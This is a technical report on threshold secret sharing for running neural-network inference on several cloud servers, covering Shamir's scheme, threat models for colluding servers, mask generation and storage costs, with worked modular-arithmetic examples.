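# Threshold Secret Sharing for Neural-Network Inference on Multiple Cloud Servers

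## The setting: a model owner, a client and several servers

Threshold secret sharing for neural-network inference is a family of cryptographic methods for running a trained neural network on several rented servers while hiding the network's weights and its input data from those servers. Inference means using a trained network to get an answer. The methods belong to secure multi-party computation (MPC). As *Concretely efficient secure multi-party computation protocols* (Feng and Yang, 2022) defines it, MPC lets a set of parties jointly compute a function on their private inputs and reveal only the output.

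A model owner holds the weights, the numbers that training has fixed. A client holds a query, such as a medical scan, and wants the network's answer to it. A group of n servers, preferably run by different companies, does the arithmetic. The owner and the client each split their secret into n shares, one per server, and each share looks like a random number on its own. In a t-out-of-n scheme, any t shares recover the secret and fewer than t reveal nothing about it. With n = 5 and t = 3, two servers that pool everything they hold learn nothing, and the client can still read its answer if two servers fail to deliver their shares of it. *SSNet* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical arrangement in which model vendors and users hand their secrets to a group of servers, which disclose the output only to authorised users.

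The owner wants to keep the model secret mostly for commercial reasons. *SONNI* (2025) cites the computing and money that go into developing a model. A stolen copy of the weights also makes it easier to craft inputs that fool the network. The client's query may be personal data, and *Scalable Multi-Party Computation Protocols for Machine Learning in the Honest-Majority Setting* (Liu, Xie and Yu, 2024) notes that laws such as HIPAA (American health privacy) and the GDPR (European data protection) constrain institutions that collect such data. The answer can be as sensitive as the query, since a diagnosis is private just like the scan behind it, so only the client should be able to combine the shares of the answer.

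### One query from start to finish

Suppose the network recognises handwritten digits in images of 28 × 28 pixels, and that there are five servers with t = 3.

The owner first splits every weight into five shares and sends each server one share of each weight. It can then disconnect, because the servers reuse the same shares for every later query. Before a query arrives, the servers also prepare a stock of shared random values that none of them knows, a phase called preprocessing. Duan and colleagues add a fourth role, a source that generates and distributes certain shares and that the other parties must trust.

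The client turns the image's 784 pixel values into integers, splits each into five shares, and sends every server one share of each. At four bytes per share, the size that Liu and colleagues use, each server receives about three kilobytes. The client can then go offline until the result is ready. *SILENZIO* (Sander and Eisenbarth, 2025) presents this as the main advantage of the arrangement over schemes that keep the client busy throughout.

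The servers then work through the network layer by layer. Each computes on its own shares, and at certain points they exchange messages. Some of these messages reveal a value to a server in the clear, but normally a random mask hides what the value stands for. Each layer's output stays in shares and becomes the next layer's input. At the end, each server holds one share of the score for each of the ten digits and sends these ten shares to the client. The client combines any three shares of each score to recover it, then picks the digit with the highest score.

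The point at which the servers hand over to the client is a design choice. In *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (2025), which deals with models of a single linear step, the servers return the weighted sum and the client does the remaining non-linear work, so the servers avoid the hardest part of the computation. This approach would not suit the inner layers of a deep network, because the client would have to stay connected and, over many queries, would see enough intermediate values to start solving for the weights.

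The network's architecture stays public throughout. In Feng and Yang's formal statement of MPC, a party learns its own input, its own output and the function. Here the function is the network without its weights, which are one of the private inputs. The servers must know the architecture because they cannot carry out a step without knowing what kind of step it is. *SecMoE* (2026) lists as public the number of layers, the size or type of each, the activation functions and the whole model architecture. *OptiPrime* (2026) does the same for the architecture and the dimensions of every array of numbers. Both works concern a client and a single server, but the same reasoning applies to n servers. A t-out-of-n system also makes public n, t, the number that identifies each server, and the number format. These methods therefore give rather little protection to an owner whose advantage lies in an unusual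 architecture rather than in the weights.

### Whole numbers modulo a prime

Neural networks normally compute with decimal fractions. In secret sharing, however, a share should be equally likely to take any possible value, which is impossible over all the integers or all the real numbers. The usual solution is a finite field consisting of the integers from 0 to p−1 for a prime p, with every result replaced by its remainder on division by p.

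The integers from 0 to (p−1)/2 represent themselves, and any larger x represents the negative number x − p. Fixed-point encoding handles fractions by multiplying each real number by a power of two and rounding to the nearest integer.

A small example with p = 127 and two fractional bits shows both. The encoding multiplies every number by 4. Field elements 0 to 63 stand for themselves, and 64 to 126 stand for −63 to −1. A weight of −1.5 becomes −6, which is field element 121, and an input of 2.25 becomes 9. Their product is 121 × 9 = 1089, whose remainder modulo 127 is 73, and 73 stands for −54. Because both numbers were multiplied by 4, the product must be divided by 16, which gives −3.375, the exact value of −1.5 × 2.25.

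The product now has four fractional bits, while the inputs had two. Without a step to remove the extra bits, they would accumulate with every layer until the numbers no longer fitted in the field. This step, called truncation, is awkward because division in a finite field is not ordinary division. Multiplying 73 by the field's inverse of 4 gives 50, when the wanted result is about −13.5. A product can also be too large for the field. If the weight had been 3, the product would have been 12 × 9 = 108, which represents −19 and decodes to about −1.19 instead of 6.75.

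Real systems use a p large enough to make such overflow rare or impossible for the given network. Liu and colleagues use p = 2³¹ − 1 with 12 fractional bits. A product then has 24 fractional bits, and their truncation method accepts integers between −2²⁹ and 2²⁹, so every weighted sum in the network must lie between −32 and 32. This range is enough for the small digit-recognition networks they test. Deeper networks need either a 61-bit prime or lower precision, according to *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses p = 2⁶¹ − 1 with 13 fractional bits.

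### Easy layers and hard layers

A neural network alternates linear layers with activation functions. A linear layer takes inputs x and computes the weighted sums Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input. In a convolutional layer, common in image recognition, a small grid of weights slides across the image and produces one weighted sum per position, which can also be written as a matrix multiplication. The most common activation function is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without an activation function between them, successive linear layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. Many image networks also use max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window and can be computed using ReLU, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b.

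Adding shared values takes little computation and no messages between servers. If each server adds its share of a to its share of b, the results are shares of a + b. Multiplying by a public constant is also local. To multiply two secrets, such as a weight and a pixel, each server multiplies its own two shares, but opening the result then takes more than t servers. One round of messages, called degree reduction, brings that number back down to t. In the protocol that Liu and colleagues use, this round requires two field elements of communication per server.

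Comparisons are harder to compute on shares. To apply ReLU, the servers need to determine, in shared form, whether the secret lies in the lower or upper half of the field, and an individual share reveals nothing about this. Additions and multiplications can only produce polynomials, and a polynomial that equals 1 on the non-negative numbers and 0 on the negative ones has (p−1)/2 zeros. Its degree is therefore at least (p−1)/2, which is more than a billion for p = 2³¹ − 1. Each layer of multiplications at most doubles the degree, so direct evaluation would take at least thirty layers in a row for a single activation.

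Practical systems therefore work with the secret's individual bits, which they also keep in shares. Primes of the form 2^ℓ − 1 are useful because the top bit of a field element then gives its sign. (In the toy field, 73 is 1001001 in binary, and the leading 1 marks it as negative.) Liu and colleagues gave a three-round ReLU protocol, but the 2025 paper *Helix* reported that one of the protocol's steps leaks private information. Zhang and colleagues calculate that with a safe replacement for that step, one ReLU takes log₂ℓ + 2 rounds and ℓ·log₂ℓ + 6 field elements per server. For ℓ = 31 this is about seven rounds and 160 field elements, compared with one round and two field elements for a multiplication. Much of the research on these systems aims to reduce this difference.

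### Origins

Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently invented threshold secret sharing in 1979 as a way to store valuable secrets such as encryption keys. Most of the systems in question are based on Shamir's version, which hides the secret in a random polynomial. In 1988 Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson showed that parties who hold such shares can compute any function of the secrets, as long as not too many of the parties are corrupt. This and other results of the late 1980s established that general MPC was possible, but it was still far from practical. According to Feng and Yang, it moved from theory to practical use only in the decade before their survey.

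Serious work on machine learning in this setting began in 2017 with SecureML, which splits the computation between two servers. ABY3 (2018) and SecureNN (2019) use three servers, and systems such as Trident and Fantastic Four use four. These systems use few servers for speed, since protocols designed for a small, fixed number of parties can use shortcuts that do not generalise. But the three- and four-server systems tolerate only one corrupted server, so they are unsuitable for a client who fears that two cloud companies might collude.

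A few earlier systems allowed any number of servers. Zhang and colleagues mention MOTION (2022), in which every pair of servers has to compute together, and a 2023 design by Alessandro Baccarini, Marina Blanton and Chen Yuan. The 2023 design uses replicated secret sharing, which gives each server several overlapping pieces of every secret. With three servers and one possible colluder, each server holds two pieces, but the number grows combinatorially. By the formula in Feng and Yang's survey, with 21 servers and up to ten colluders, each server would need 184,756 pieces for each secret number, compared with one under Shamir's scheme.

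Two systems of 2024 took that route. Duan and colleagues built theirs on Shamir's scheme and tested it with up to five servers. Liu and colleagues tested theirs with up to 63 parties, running on eleven physical machines, and later work is usually compared with their protocol. Zhang and colleagues reduce its traffic by packing several secrets into one polynomial. *Scalable Honest-majority MPC for Machine Learning from Mixed Secret Sharings* (Li, Hao and Chen, 2026) combines different kinds of sharing and reports 3.6 to 6.1 times less communication. Both 2024 systems assume semi-honest servers, which follow the protocol but try to learn what they can. *SMASH*, presented in 2026, is designed for large language models and allows for servers that may cheat.

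### Whom the alternatives ask the user to trust

Secret sharing is one of three main ways to compute on data that the computer's operator should not see. Another, fully homomorphic encryption, lets a single server calculate directly on encrypted data, but this takes a lot of computation. The client has to trust that a mathematical problem is hard and that it can keep its own key safe, but it needs no assumption about how servers behave towards each other. When the model has a separate owner, the weights may need protection too. Of the twelve homomorphic inference systems that Sander and Eisenbarth list, only two also encrypt the weights, so in the others whoever runs the server sees the model. To protect both the data and the weights, *SONNI* gives the client and the model provider a key each and requires both keys for decryption.

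Another approach is trusted hardware, in which the processor seals off a region that the machine's operator cannot read. The computation runs at close to normal speed, but the user has to trust the manufacturer and the chip. Sander and Eisenbarth note that researchers have often broken such protections, especially through side channels, which are indirect traces such as timing.

Secret sharing relies on separate organisations, rather than a chip, to protect the data, and assumes that no t of the servers will pool what they hold. Sander and Eisenbarth, who favour encryption, object that this can be difficult to guarantee, particularly when the servers belong to the same organisation or fall under the same jurisdiction. The objection is fair, and raising t only partly answers it, because five servers rented from one company offer protection closer to that of one server than of five independent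 ones.

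## Who may collude, and what the servers are assumed to do

The protection a threshold gives depends on who runs the servers and how badly they might behave. Security proofs model this with an adversary, an imagined opponent who controls some of the servers and wants everyone else's secrets. Liu and colleagues assume the standard static, semi-honest adversary. Static means that the adversary chooses at most t−1 servers before the protocol starts and keeps the same ones until the end. Semi-honest means that these corrupted servers run the protocol exactly as written, but the adversary collects and studies every share they hold, every random number they generate and every message they receive.

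The semi-honest model covers a curious administrator, a thief who copies a server's disk, and a court that orders a company to hand over its records. All three get the same material without changing what the server does. The model does not cover a malicious server, which sends a false share or skips a step. Catching such a server takes extra checks.

### Static and adaptive corruption

A static adversary chooses which servers to corrupt before the protocol starts, while an adaptive adversary can choose as it runs. Suppose the adversary can corrupt 31 of 63 servers, and a badly designed protocol picks 31 servers at random, announces their names, and splits the secret so that those 31 together can recover it. The protocol is secure against a static adversary, which has only about a one in 9 × 10¹⁷ chance of having chosen the same 31 servers. An adaptive adversary can read the announcement,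 corrupt the servers on the list, and recover the secret.

NIST (2026), the US standards institute, is concerned about protocols like this. Its call for schemes that split cryptographic operations, such as signing, among several parties requires submitters to at least argue, if not prove, that their scheme remains secure under adaptive corruption. They must also discuss a mobile adversary, which moves from server to server over many runs of the protocol.

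The mobile adversary matters for inference because shares of the weights may stay on the servers for months. With t = 3, an intruder who copies one server's shares in January, loses access, and breaks into two others by June can recover every weight, even if it never controlled two servers at once. Resharing helps because the servers periodically replace their shares with fresh ones of the same secret, which can't be combined with old copies to recover it. Inference protocols based on Shamir's scheme don't rely on a random committee to protect their secrets, so they avoid the failure with the 63 servers. Still, Liu and colleagues prove their protocol secure only in the static case.

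### Channels and software

The proofs also make assumptions about the network. Liu and colleagues assume that every pair of servers has an authenticated channel, so that nobody can pose as a server. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the channels are private, and that they are synchronous, meaning messages arrive within a known time. In practice both protocols need private channels, because the servers send each other shares. Someone who taps the client's connection and records three of its five outgoing shares can recover the query without corrupting any server. Ordinary encrypted connections prevent this as long as the encryption keys are genuine.

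The proof also assumes that the software is correct. Each server must generate random numbers that the others cannot predict, and must never use a mask twice. *FuseFSS* (2026), a two-server system for language models, explains why masks must not be reused. If the servers hide x₁ and x₂ with the same mask r and open both results, anyone who sees them can compute (x₁ + r) − (x₂ + r) = x₁ − x₂. The proof no longer applies to a program with this bug, even if its operator is honest. If all n operators install the same program from one supplier, a bug or back door in it affects all of them. Duan and colleagues set aside attacks through the cloud's network, virtualisation and hardware as a separate research problem.

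### What each coalition can learn

Servers may collude with each other, and the client or the model owner may help them. The table assumes that the protocol works as intended and that everyone follows it.

| Coalition | Query and answer | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| t−1 servers | Hidden | Hidden |
| t−1 servers and the client | The client already knows them | Hidden, apart from what the answers imply |
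| t−1 servers and the model owner | Hidden | The owner already knows them |
| t−1 servers, the owner and all clients but one | The last client's stay hidden | The owner already knows them |
| t servers | Exposed | Exposed |

If t−1 servers collude, they can see the architecture and the size and arrival time of each query. They cannot reconstruct the answer, because together they hold only t−1 shares of each score.

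If a client joins the colluding servers, they also learn its query and answer. The weights stay hidden except for what can be worked out from the answers. No secret-sharing scheme can prevent that, since the client is entitled to its answers. However, a client who receives shares of the answer from all the servers can reconstruct the whole polynomial, not just the score hidden in it. As Duan and colleagues point out, the coefficients of a product's polynomial depend on those of its two factors. The servers therefore add fresh random shares of zero, which change every coefficient except the secret.

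If the servers collude with the model owner, they have the weights and can try to recover the query. This coalition is the main reason the output of every inner layer has to stay hidden, since someone who knows a layer's weights can work backwards from its output. Duan and colleagues illustrate this by running a convolution with random weights on an image. The output still reveals much of the original.

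Any t servers that collude can recover the weights, the current query, and every earlier query whose shares they kept. Their operators could even compare old records two years later, and the protocol would show no trace of it because every server had followed the rules. Deleting the shares after each query would limit the damage, but the client cannot check that a server has done so.

### Operators rather than machines

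The proof does not depend on how the adversary gained control of its servers, so the threshold has to count operators who decide independently.

If five servers use t = 3, and company A runs two of them, B runs two and C runs one, then any two companies together hold at least three shares, so the arrangement protects the secrets about as well as a 2-out-of-3 scheme. If A runs three, it can recover everything alone. In general, the protection depends on the smallest group of operators whose servers add up to t. People outside the server companies can count as operators too, such as a contractor with administrator passwords at several of them. From the client's point of view, a model owner who runs one of the servers counts as one of the t−1 colluding servers the scheme can tolerate, so t−1 of the other servers are enough to expose the query.

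Published speed tests provide little evidence about whether servers are independent. Duan and colleagues ran their main tests with all servers in Amazon's Northern Virginia region. Liu and colleagues ran 63 parties on eleven machines, so at least one machine held six or more. These setups are fine for measuring speed, but a deployment set up the same way would have far fewer independent operators than servers.

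### Three published threat models

Three of the systems based on Shamir's scheme state their limits in different notations. Duan and colleagues use k for the number of shares that recover a secret, and Liu and colleagues use t for the number of corrupted servers, which this report writes as t−1. The table converts all three to this report's notation, in which k is the number of secrets packed into one polynomial.

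| Work | Servers needed | Servers that may collude | Example: n = 21, t = 11 | Who else may join them | Who makes the masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | n ≥ 2t−1 | t−1 | 10 | All but one of the model owners and clients | A trusted source |
| Liu and colleagues | n ≥ 2t−1 | t−1 | 10 | Nobody: the n parties are the data owners | The servers together |
| Zhang and colleagues | n ≥ 2t−1 | t−k | 9 if k = 2, 7 if k = 4 | Nobody: the n parties hold the inputs | The servers together |

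All three assume semi-honest behaviour and an honest majority. They need the majority because multiplying two shared secrets gives a polynomial of degree 2t−2, which takes 2t−1 shares to determine. An owner therefore cannot raise t to n for maximum safety.

Packing lowers the limit on colluding servers because a polynomial of degree t−1 has t coefficients, and fixing k secrets in it leaves only t−k coefficients random. With n = 21 and four secrets per polynomial, eight colluding servers may learn something, although recovering all four secrets still takes eleven. Whether the reduced communication justifies tolerating three fewer colluders depends on how many independent operators the user can find.

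The two systems that tolerate t−1 colluders also differ in whom they count toward that limit. Liu and colleagues treat a data owner as one of the n parties, so a corrupted owner counts as one of the t−1 colluders. Duan and colleagues allow corrupted clients and owners to collude with t−1 corrupted servers, which suits a public cloud service better, but their system needs an additional participant who must not be corrupted.

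Other techniques do not require an honest majority. *SECO* (Chen and Khisti, 2024) combines homomorphic encryption with garbled circuits, a way of evaluating an encrypted logic circuit, and protects the user's input even when most of the servers are corrupt. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* keeps inputs private as long as one server is honest. It also gives correct answers with up to n−2 malicious servers, but this requires a semi-honest trusted third party, which can be one of the clients.

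### The dealer who knows the masks

In Duan and colleagues' design, the trusted source makes the random masks and distributes shares of them before any query arrives. During a query, one server, which they call the elite party, collects shares and opens masked values to truncate them or apply an activation function.

In the toy field with p = 127, let the secret be x = 73, which represents −54, and let the mask be 100. The elite server sees (73 + 100) mod 127 = 46. If the mask is equally likely to be any field element, the server cannot learn anything about x from 46. But the dealer knows the mask, and if it shares the mask with the elite server, the two can recover the secret by computing 46 − 100 = −54.

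Together, the dealer and a single server can read every value that the server opens, in every layer, however large t is. For activation functions, the server sees x multiplied by a mask β, and the dealer can divide by β to recover x. The threat model of Duan and colleagues rules this out by stating that the adversary cannot corrupt the source, but a reader who remembers only "t−1 out of n" will miss this exception. Duan and colleagues suggest generating the masks inside trusted hardware, which again requires trusting a chip.

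Dealers are common in related work. *FuseFSS* uses a "conceptual dealer" to prepare its random material. *SoK* (2021), a survey of private methods for training decision trees, describes an earlier two-party protocol with the same weakness, in which the assisting third party can collude with one participant to expose the other's data.

The servers can replace the dealer by making the masks themselves:

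1. Each server picks a random number and splits it into n shares with the usual t-out-of-n scheme.
2. It sends one share to each of the other servers and keeps one.
3. Each server adds up the n shares it now holds. The result is its share of the sum of all n random numbers, and this sum is the mask.

Suppose five servers pick 40, 90, 12, 55 and 30. The sum is 227, which is 100 modulo 127, the same mask as before, but now nobody knows it. If the first two servers collude, they know their own numbers add up to 130, or 3 modulo 127. The other three numbers could still add up to anything modulo 127, so every mask remains equally likely, and even one honest server's random number would be enough to hide the sum.

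Duan and colleagues describe this method as an alternative to their source and note that it takes more communication. The method does not work directly for the multiplicative masks, because the servers need shares of both β and 1/β, and the reciprocal of a sum is not the sum of the reciprocals (1/2 + 1/3 is not 1/5). In the standard workaround, the servers make a second random number s and open the product βs. Each server then multiplies its share of s by the inverse of βs, which gives it a share of 1/β.

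Making only one mask per round is also wasteful. If the colluders know at most t−1 of the n random numbers, at least n−t+1 remain unknown to them, and a fixed public matrix can turn the n sharings into n−t+1 independent masks. With 21 servers and t = 11, one round gives eleven masks. Liu and colleagues estimate that an ordinary random mask requires about two field elements of communication per server. They reduce this to one with a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short shared seed into many random-looking numbers, so that servers can compute some shares instead of receiving them. The guarantee then also depends on the generator and holds only against an adversary with limited computing power, as Liu and colleagues assume.

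For one query to their largest test network with 63 parties, Liu and colleagues measured 18.3 megabytes of traffic per party during preparation and 2.8 megabytes during the query. The servers can do the preparation overnight, however, and a user who adopted a threshold scheme to avoid trusting any one company would probably accept the extra traffic.

### How reasonable is the semi-honest assumption?

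Schemes of this kind usually assume both that the servers follow the protocol and that no t of them pool their data. *Outsourcing Multi-Party Computation* (Kamara, Mohassel and Raykova, 2011) separates the two assumptions. It studies a single powerful server that helps parties with private inputs, and one of its protocols stays secure when the server cheats, provided the server does not collude with the parties.

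Their case for non-collusion is that pooling data may be physically impossible, too expensive, illegal or against the companies' interests. Attackers who break into different servers may also have no opportunity to coordinate. *P2RAG* (2026), a two-server system for searching private documents, repeats these reasons and cites two products that rely on split trust. Signal's recovery service uses secure hardware from different makers, and Coinbase's wallet service divides its work between a company server and the user's device. Both show that companies will build products on the assumption, though neither runs neural networks on rented clouds.

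A cloud company that tampered with a customer's program instead of following the protocol would break its contract and risk its reputation. It might also leave evidence, such as wrong answers or odd messages in another company's logs, whereas reading its own memory would leave none. The semi-honest model therefore covers the misconduct that is hardest to detect and leaves the rest to contracts and audits. It also avoids the work of checking every step.

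The assumptions about the servers are weakest against an intruder, who is bound by no contract and can change a server's software at will. Kamara and colleagues argue that different attackers may well fail to coordinate, but if all the servers run the same software, one attacker can use a single unpatched flaw to enter several of them.

In its call for schemes, NIST requires a proof of security against malicious parties, although it accepts schemes that need a clearly identified trusted setup. The semi-honest proofs in the table would not meet this requirement. The comparison is not quite fair, because the call covers cryptographic operations rather than neural networks, but a hospital's scans may deserve the same protection as a signing key. Chen and Khisti object to assuming an honest majority, which they call a strong requirement that may not match practice, but they still assume that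 their own servers follow the protocol.

A protocol also needs an assumption about its clients. *SecureRouter* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026) assumes that the client and the servers all follow the protocol. *P2RAG* assumes that users may cheat in any way, but that the servers follow the protocol and the data owners are honest. *P2RAG*'s assumptions seem more realistic for a public service, where the operators have signed contracts and anyone can become a client.

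The semi-honest model fits rather well when an owner or client is worried about curious staff, stolen backups or orders to hand over stored data. It fits poorly when they are mainly worried about an attacker who takes full control of a server. Liu and colleagues expect standard techniques to extend their protocol to that case, but their proofs and timings cover only servers that follow the protocol.

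## Splitting the model and the query into shares

The guarantee about t−1 colluding servers depends on how the owner and the client split their numbers before any server sees them. The usual method relies on the fact that t points with different horizontal coordinates determine exactly one polynomial of degree at most t−1, just as two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) uses the polynomial's value at zero as the secret and hands out other points on the curve as shares.

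### Shamir's scheme

To split a secret s among n servers with threshold t, the owner does the following, with all arithmetic modulo p:

1. Pick t−1 random numbers a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, each equally likely to be any integer from 0 to p−1.
2. Form the polynomial f(z) = s + a₁z + a₂z² + … + aₜ₋₁zᵗ⁻¹. Its value at 0 is s.
3. Send f(1) to server 1, f(2) to server 2, and so on up to f(n).

The server numbers are public. No server can have the number 0, because its share would be the secret itself. The prime p must be larger than n so that each server can have a different nonzero number.

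Anyone who holds t shares can recover the secret by Lagrange interpolation, which writes f(0) as a weighted sum of the shares:

f(0) = Σ λᵢ·f(i), where λᵢ is the product of j/(j − i) over all the other servers j in the group.

Dividing here means multiplying by an inverse modulo p. For t = 3 and servers 1, 2 and 3, the multipliers are 3, −3 and 1, so the secret is 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). The multipliers depend only on which servers take part, so, as Duan and colleagues point out, the parties can compute them in advance, and a client can use the same three multipliers for every score in its answer.

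### Two weights and two inputs

In a small 2-out-of-3 example, the owner has two weights, 3 and −2, and the client has two inputs, 5 and 4. With t = 2 the polynomials are straight lines, and p = 101 keeps the numbers small. All four values are whole numbers, so they need no fixed-point encoding. The weight −2 becomes field element 99.

| Secret | Polynomial | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
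| Weight 3 | 3 + 10z | 13 | 23 | 33 |
| Weight −2 | 99 + 7z | 5 | 12 | 19 |
| Input 5 | 5 + 20z | 25 | 45 | 65 |
| Input 4 | 4 + 50z | 54 | 3 | 53 |

Server 1's share of the second weight, for instance, is 99 + 7 = 106, which is 5 modulo 101. The shares do not reveal that the second weight, −2, is negative or that the two inputs are close together.

Any two servers can recover a secret. Servers 1 and 2 use the multipliers 2 and −1, which give 2 × 13 − 23 = 3, the first weight. Servers 2 and 3 use 3 and −2, which give 3 × 23 − 2 × 33 = 3. Servers 1 and 3 need 3/2 and −1/2. The inverse of 2 modulo 101 is 51, since 2 × 51 = 102, so these multipliers become 52 and 50. The sum 52 × 13 + 50 × 33 is 2326, or 23 × 101 + 3, which equals 3 modulo 101.

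### Why t−1 shares reveal nothing

Server 1 holds 25 as its share of the client's first input. It also has the method and p, so it can work out that the input plus the slope of the line equals 25 modulo 101. If the input is 5, the slope must be 20, and if the input is 60, the slope must be 66, because 60 + 66 = 126, which is 25 modulo 101. Each of the 101 possible inputs goes with exactly one slope, and the client was equally likely to pick any slope. Server 1 would therefore have received 25 with probability 1/101 whatever the input was.

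The same argument works for any t. Suppose t−1 servers pool their shares to test whether the secret is some value s′. This guess adds the point (0, s′) to the t−1 points they hold, and exactly one polynomial of degree at most t−1 passes through all t points. Lagrange's formula gives one. There cannot be a second, because the difference between the two would have t zeros, and a non-zero polynomial of degree at most t−1 has at most t−1 zeros. So each candidate secret fits exactly one choice of the t−1 random coefficients. The owner makes each choice with probability 1/pᵗ⁻¹, so the colluding servers were equally likely to see these shares under every candidate.

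Colluding servers that hold fewer shares than the threshold learn nothing new about the secret from those shares. If they already know that most pixels in a medical scan are black, they still know it, but they cannot use the shares to work out which ones. Shamir describes all possible values of the secret as equally likely, which is true only if they were equally likely before the servers saw the shares. The proof does not rely on limits to the servers' computing power, so a faster computer does not help them.

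The scheme needs every random coefficient to be drawn uniformly, with zero as a possible value. If a programmer excluded zero for the highest coefficient to make the polynomial's degree exactly t−1, Server 1, whose share is 25, could rule out 25 as the client's input, because an input of 25 would give that share only if the slope were zero. This leak is tiny with a 31-bit prime, but allowing zero prevents it with no extra work.

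The arithmetic modulo p matters more, because without it a single share can limit the possible values of the input. If the client in the example left out the remainders and used whole numbers between 0 and 100, a share of 25 would mean that the input was at most 25. Real numbers have a similar problem. *PraxiMLP* (2025), a three-server system for small neural networks, splits real numbers directly and therefore promises only "practical security", meaning that any range an attacker can infer for a secret is still infinite or too large to search. Suppose a secret is the sum of three real numbers, and a server knows that two of them add up to 1,002 and that the third lies between −1,000 and 1,000. The secret is then between 2 and 2,002. That range contains infinitely many real numbers, but the server has still learned that the secret is positive, and therefore that ReLU would leave it unchanged.

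### From one weight to a whole model

To share a model, the owner repeats the procedure for every weight, using fresh random coefficients each time. If the owner used the slope 10 for both weights in the example, Server 1 would hold 13 and 99 + 10 = 109, which is 8 modulo 101. The difference between these shares, 13 − 8 = 5, equals the difference between the weights, 3 − (−2). An owner who reused one slope for a whole layer would reveal all its weights to each server, up to a single unknown constant. Similarly, a client who reused random coefficients for two images would reveal the difference between the images to each server.

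With fresh coefficients, the shares that any t−1 servers hold are independent random numbers, however regular the weights are. Unlike a mask, the weight shares are safe to reuse for every query, because the servers never open them. The servers open only intermediate values, each under a new mask.

Each server stores one field element per weight. Shamir lists among the scheme's advantages that a share is no larger than the secret. An element takes four bytes with the prime 2³¹ − 1 and eight with 2⁶¹ − 1, so a network with 100 million weights takes 400 or 800 megabytes per server, or 2 or 4 gigabytes across five servers. A language model with seven billion weights would need 28 or 56 gigabytes per server, compared with 14 gigabytes for an ordinary unencrypted copy at 16 bits per weight. Raising t from 3 to 11 does not change the size of a share and only requires the owner to generate more random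 coefficients.

The owner has to upload all this once. It can cut the traffic by about half if it is willing to rely on a pseudorandom generator, as Liu and colleagues do for the servers' masks. In the example, the owner sends server 1 a short seed, and both expand it into server 1's share, 13. The points (0, 3) and (1, 13) determine the line 3 + 10z, so the owner computes the remaining shares, 23 and 33, and sends those in full. In general, t−1 servers can get a seed instead of their shares. With five servers and t = 3, the upload for 100 million weights falls from 2 gigabytes to 1.2, and with 21 servers and t = 11 it falls from 8.4 to 4.4.

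Stored weights are unlikely to limit a real system. Zhang and colleagues found that Liu and colleagues' protocol ran out of memory on VGG16, a 16-layer image network, when they ran 63 parties on eleven machines with 64 gigabytes each. Even the full-sized VGG16 has only about 138 million weights. At eight bytes per weight, six parties on one machine would need less than seven gigabytes to store the weights. Most of the memory must have gone to something else, probably the random values prepared for each activation and the intermediate results.

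An owner that kept its polynomials can add a server later without changing the other servers' shares, provided t stays the same. A fourth server in the example would receive 3 + 40 = 43 as its share of the first weight. Shamir also suggests giving important people several points each, so that a company president with three points can meet a threshold of three alone. In a cloud deployment, giving one operator several shares is usually a mistake, but an owner could do it deliberately if it trusted that operator much more than the rest.

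### Additive sharing

Many two- and three-server systems use a simpler method called additive sharing. The owner picks n−1 random numbers and chooses the last one so that all n add up to the secret. The weight 3 could become 40, 90 and 75, which sum to 205, or 3 modulo 101. Any two of these numbers are independent of the secret, because the third could bring the total to any value. Additive sharing therefore hides the secret from n−1 colluding servers, the most any scheme can tolerate. *SecureRouter* uses two shares and gives one to the user and the other to the model provider.

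The drawback is that recovering the secret takes all n shares. If the server with 75 loses its disk, the other two are left with 40 and 90, which fit every possible weight equally well. The owner has to upload the model again, and the answer to any query in progress is lost.

Duan and colleagues give this fragility as one reason for choosing Shamir's scheme, where any t shares are enough. Shamir recommended n = 2t−1 for storing keys because the owner can then lose t−1 shares and still recover the secret, while a thief who steals t−1 others learns nothing. This tolerance for lost shares helps less during inference, because multiplying two shared secrets needs the shares of 2t−1 servers. With n = 2t−1, every server therefore has to stay online throughout the computation, and the spare shares protect only the stored weights and the delivery of the answer. For the computation to survive the loss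 of two servers, the owner needs n = 2t+1, or seven servers when t = 3.

Additive sharing also has the advantage of working modulo a power of two. Processors do this arithmetic natively, since a 32-bit addition that overflows drops the extra bit. Shamir's scheme fails with such a modulus. Modulo 128, for example, server 2's share of a secret s would be s + 2a, which is even exactly when s is even, so that server alone would learn the secret's last bit. Servers 1 and 3 also couldn't reconstruct the secret, because they would have to divide by 2, which has no inverse modulo 128.

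### Replicated sharing

Replicated sharing keeps the convenient arithmetic and can tolerate the loss of a server. The owner splits the secret additively into more pieces and gives each piece to several servers. With three servers and t = 2, the owner could again split the weight 3 into 40, 90 and 75, giving server 1 the pieces 90 and 75, server 2 the pieces 40 and 75, and server 3 the pieces 40 and 90. Each server lacks one piece, so its pieces alone reveal nothing about the weight, but any two servers together hold all three. *PraxiMLP* arranges its real-valued pieces the same way.

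For general n and t, the owner makes one piece for every group of t−1 servers and gives it to every server outside that group. Any t−1 colluders lack the piece made for their group, while any t servers together have every piece. Baccarini, Blanton and Yuan, in *Multi-Party Replicated Secret Sharing over a Ring*, give the example of four servers, two of which may collude. Four servers form six pairs, so there are six pieces, and each server stores three of them.

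In general, replicated sharing splits a secret into C(n, t−1) pieces, where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n, and each server stores C(n−1, t−1) of them. Shamir's paper opens with a puzzle that has the same count. Eleven scientists want to lock up documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can, which requires 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist. Replicated sharing among eleven servers with t = 6 likewise takes 462 pieces per secret, with 252 on each server.

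The table shows what this means for the network with 100 million weights, at four bytes per piece.

| Servers | t | Pieces of each weight per server | Storage per server, replicated | Storage per server, Shamir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 GB | 0.4 GB |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 2.4 GB | 0.4 GB |
| 7 | 4 | 20 | 8 GB | 0.4 GB |
| 11 | 6 | 252 | 101 GB | 0.4 GB |
| 21 | 11 | 184,756 | 74 TB | 0.4 GB |

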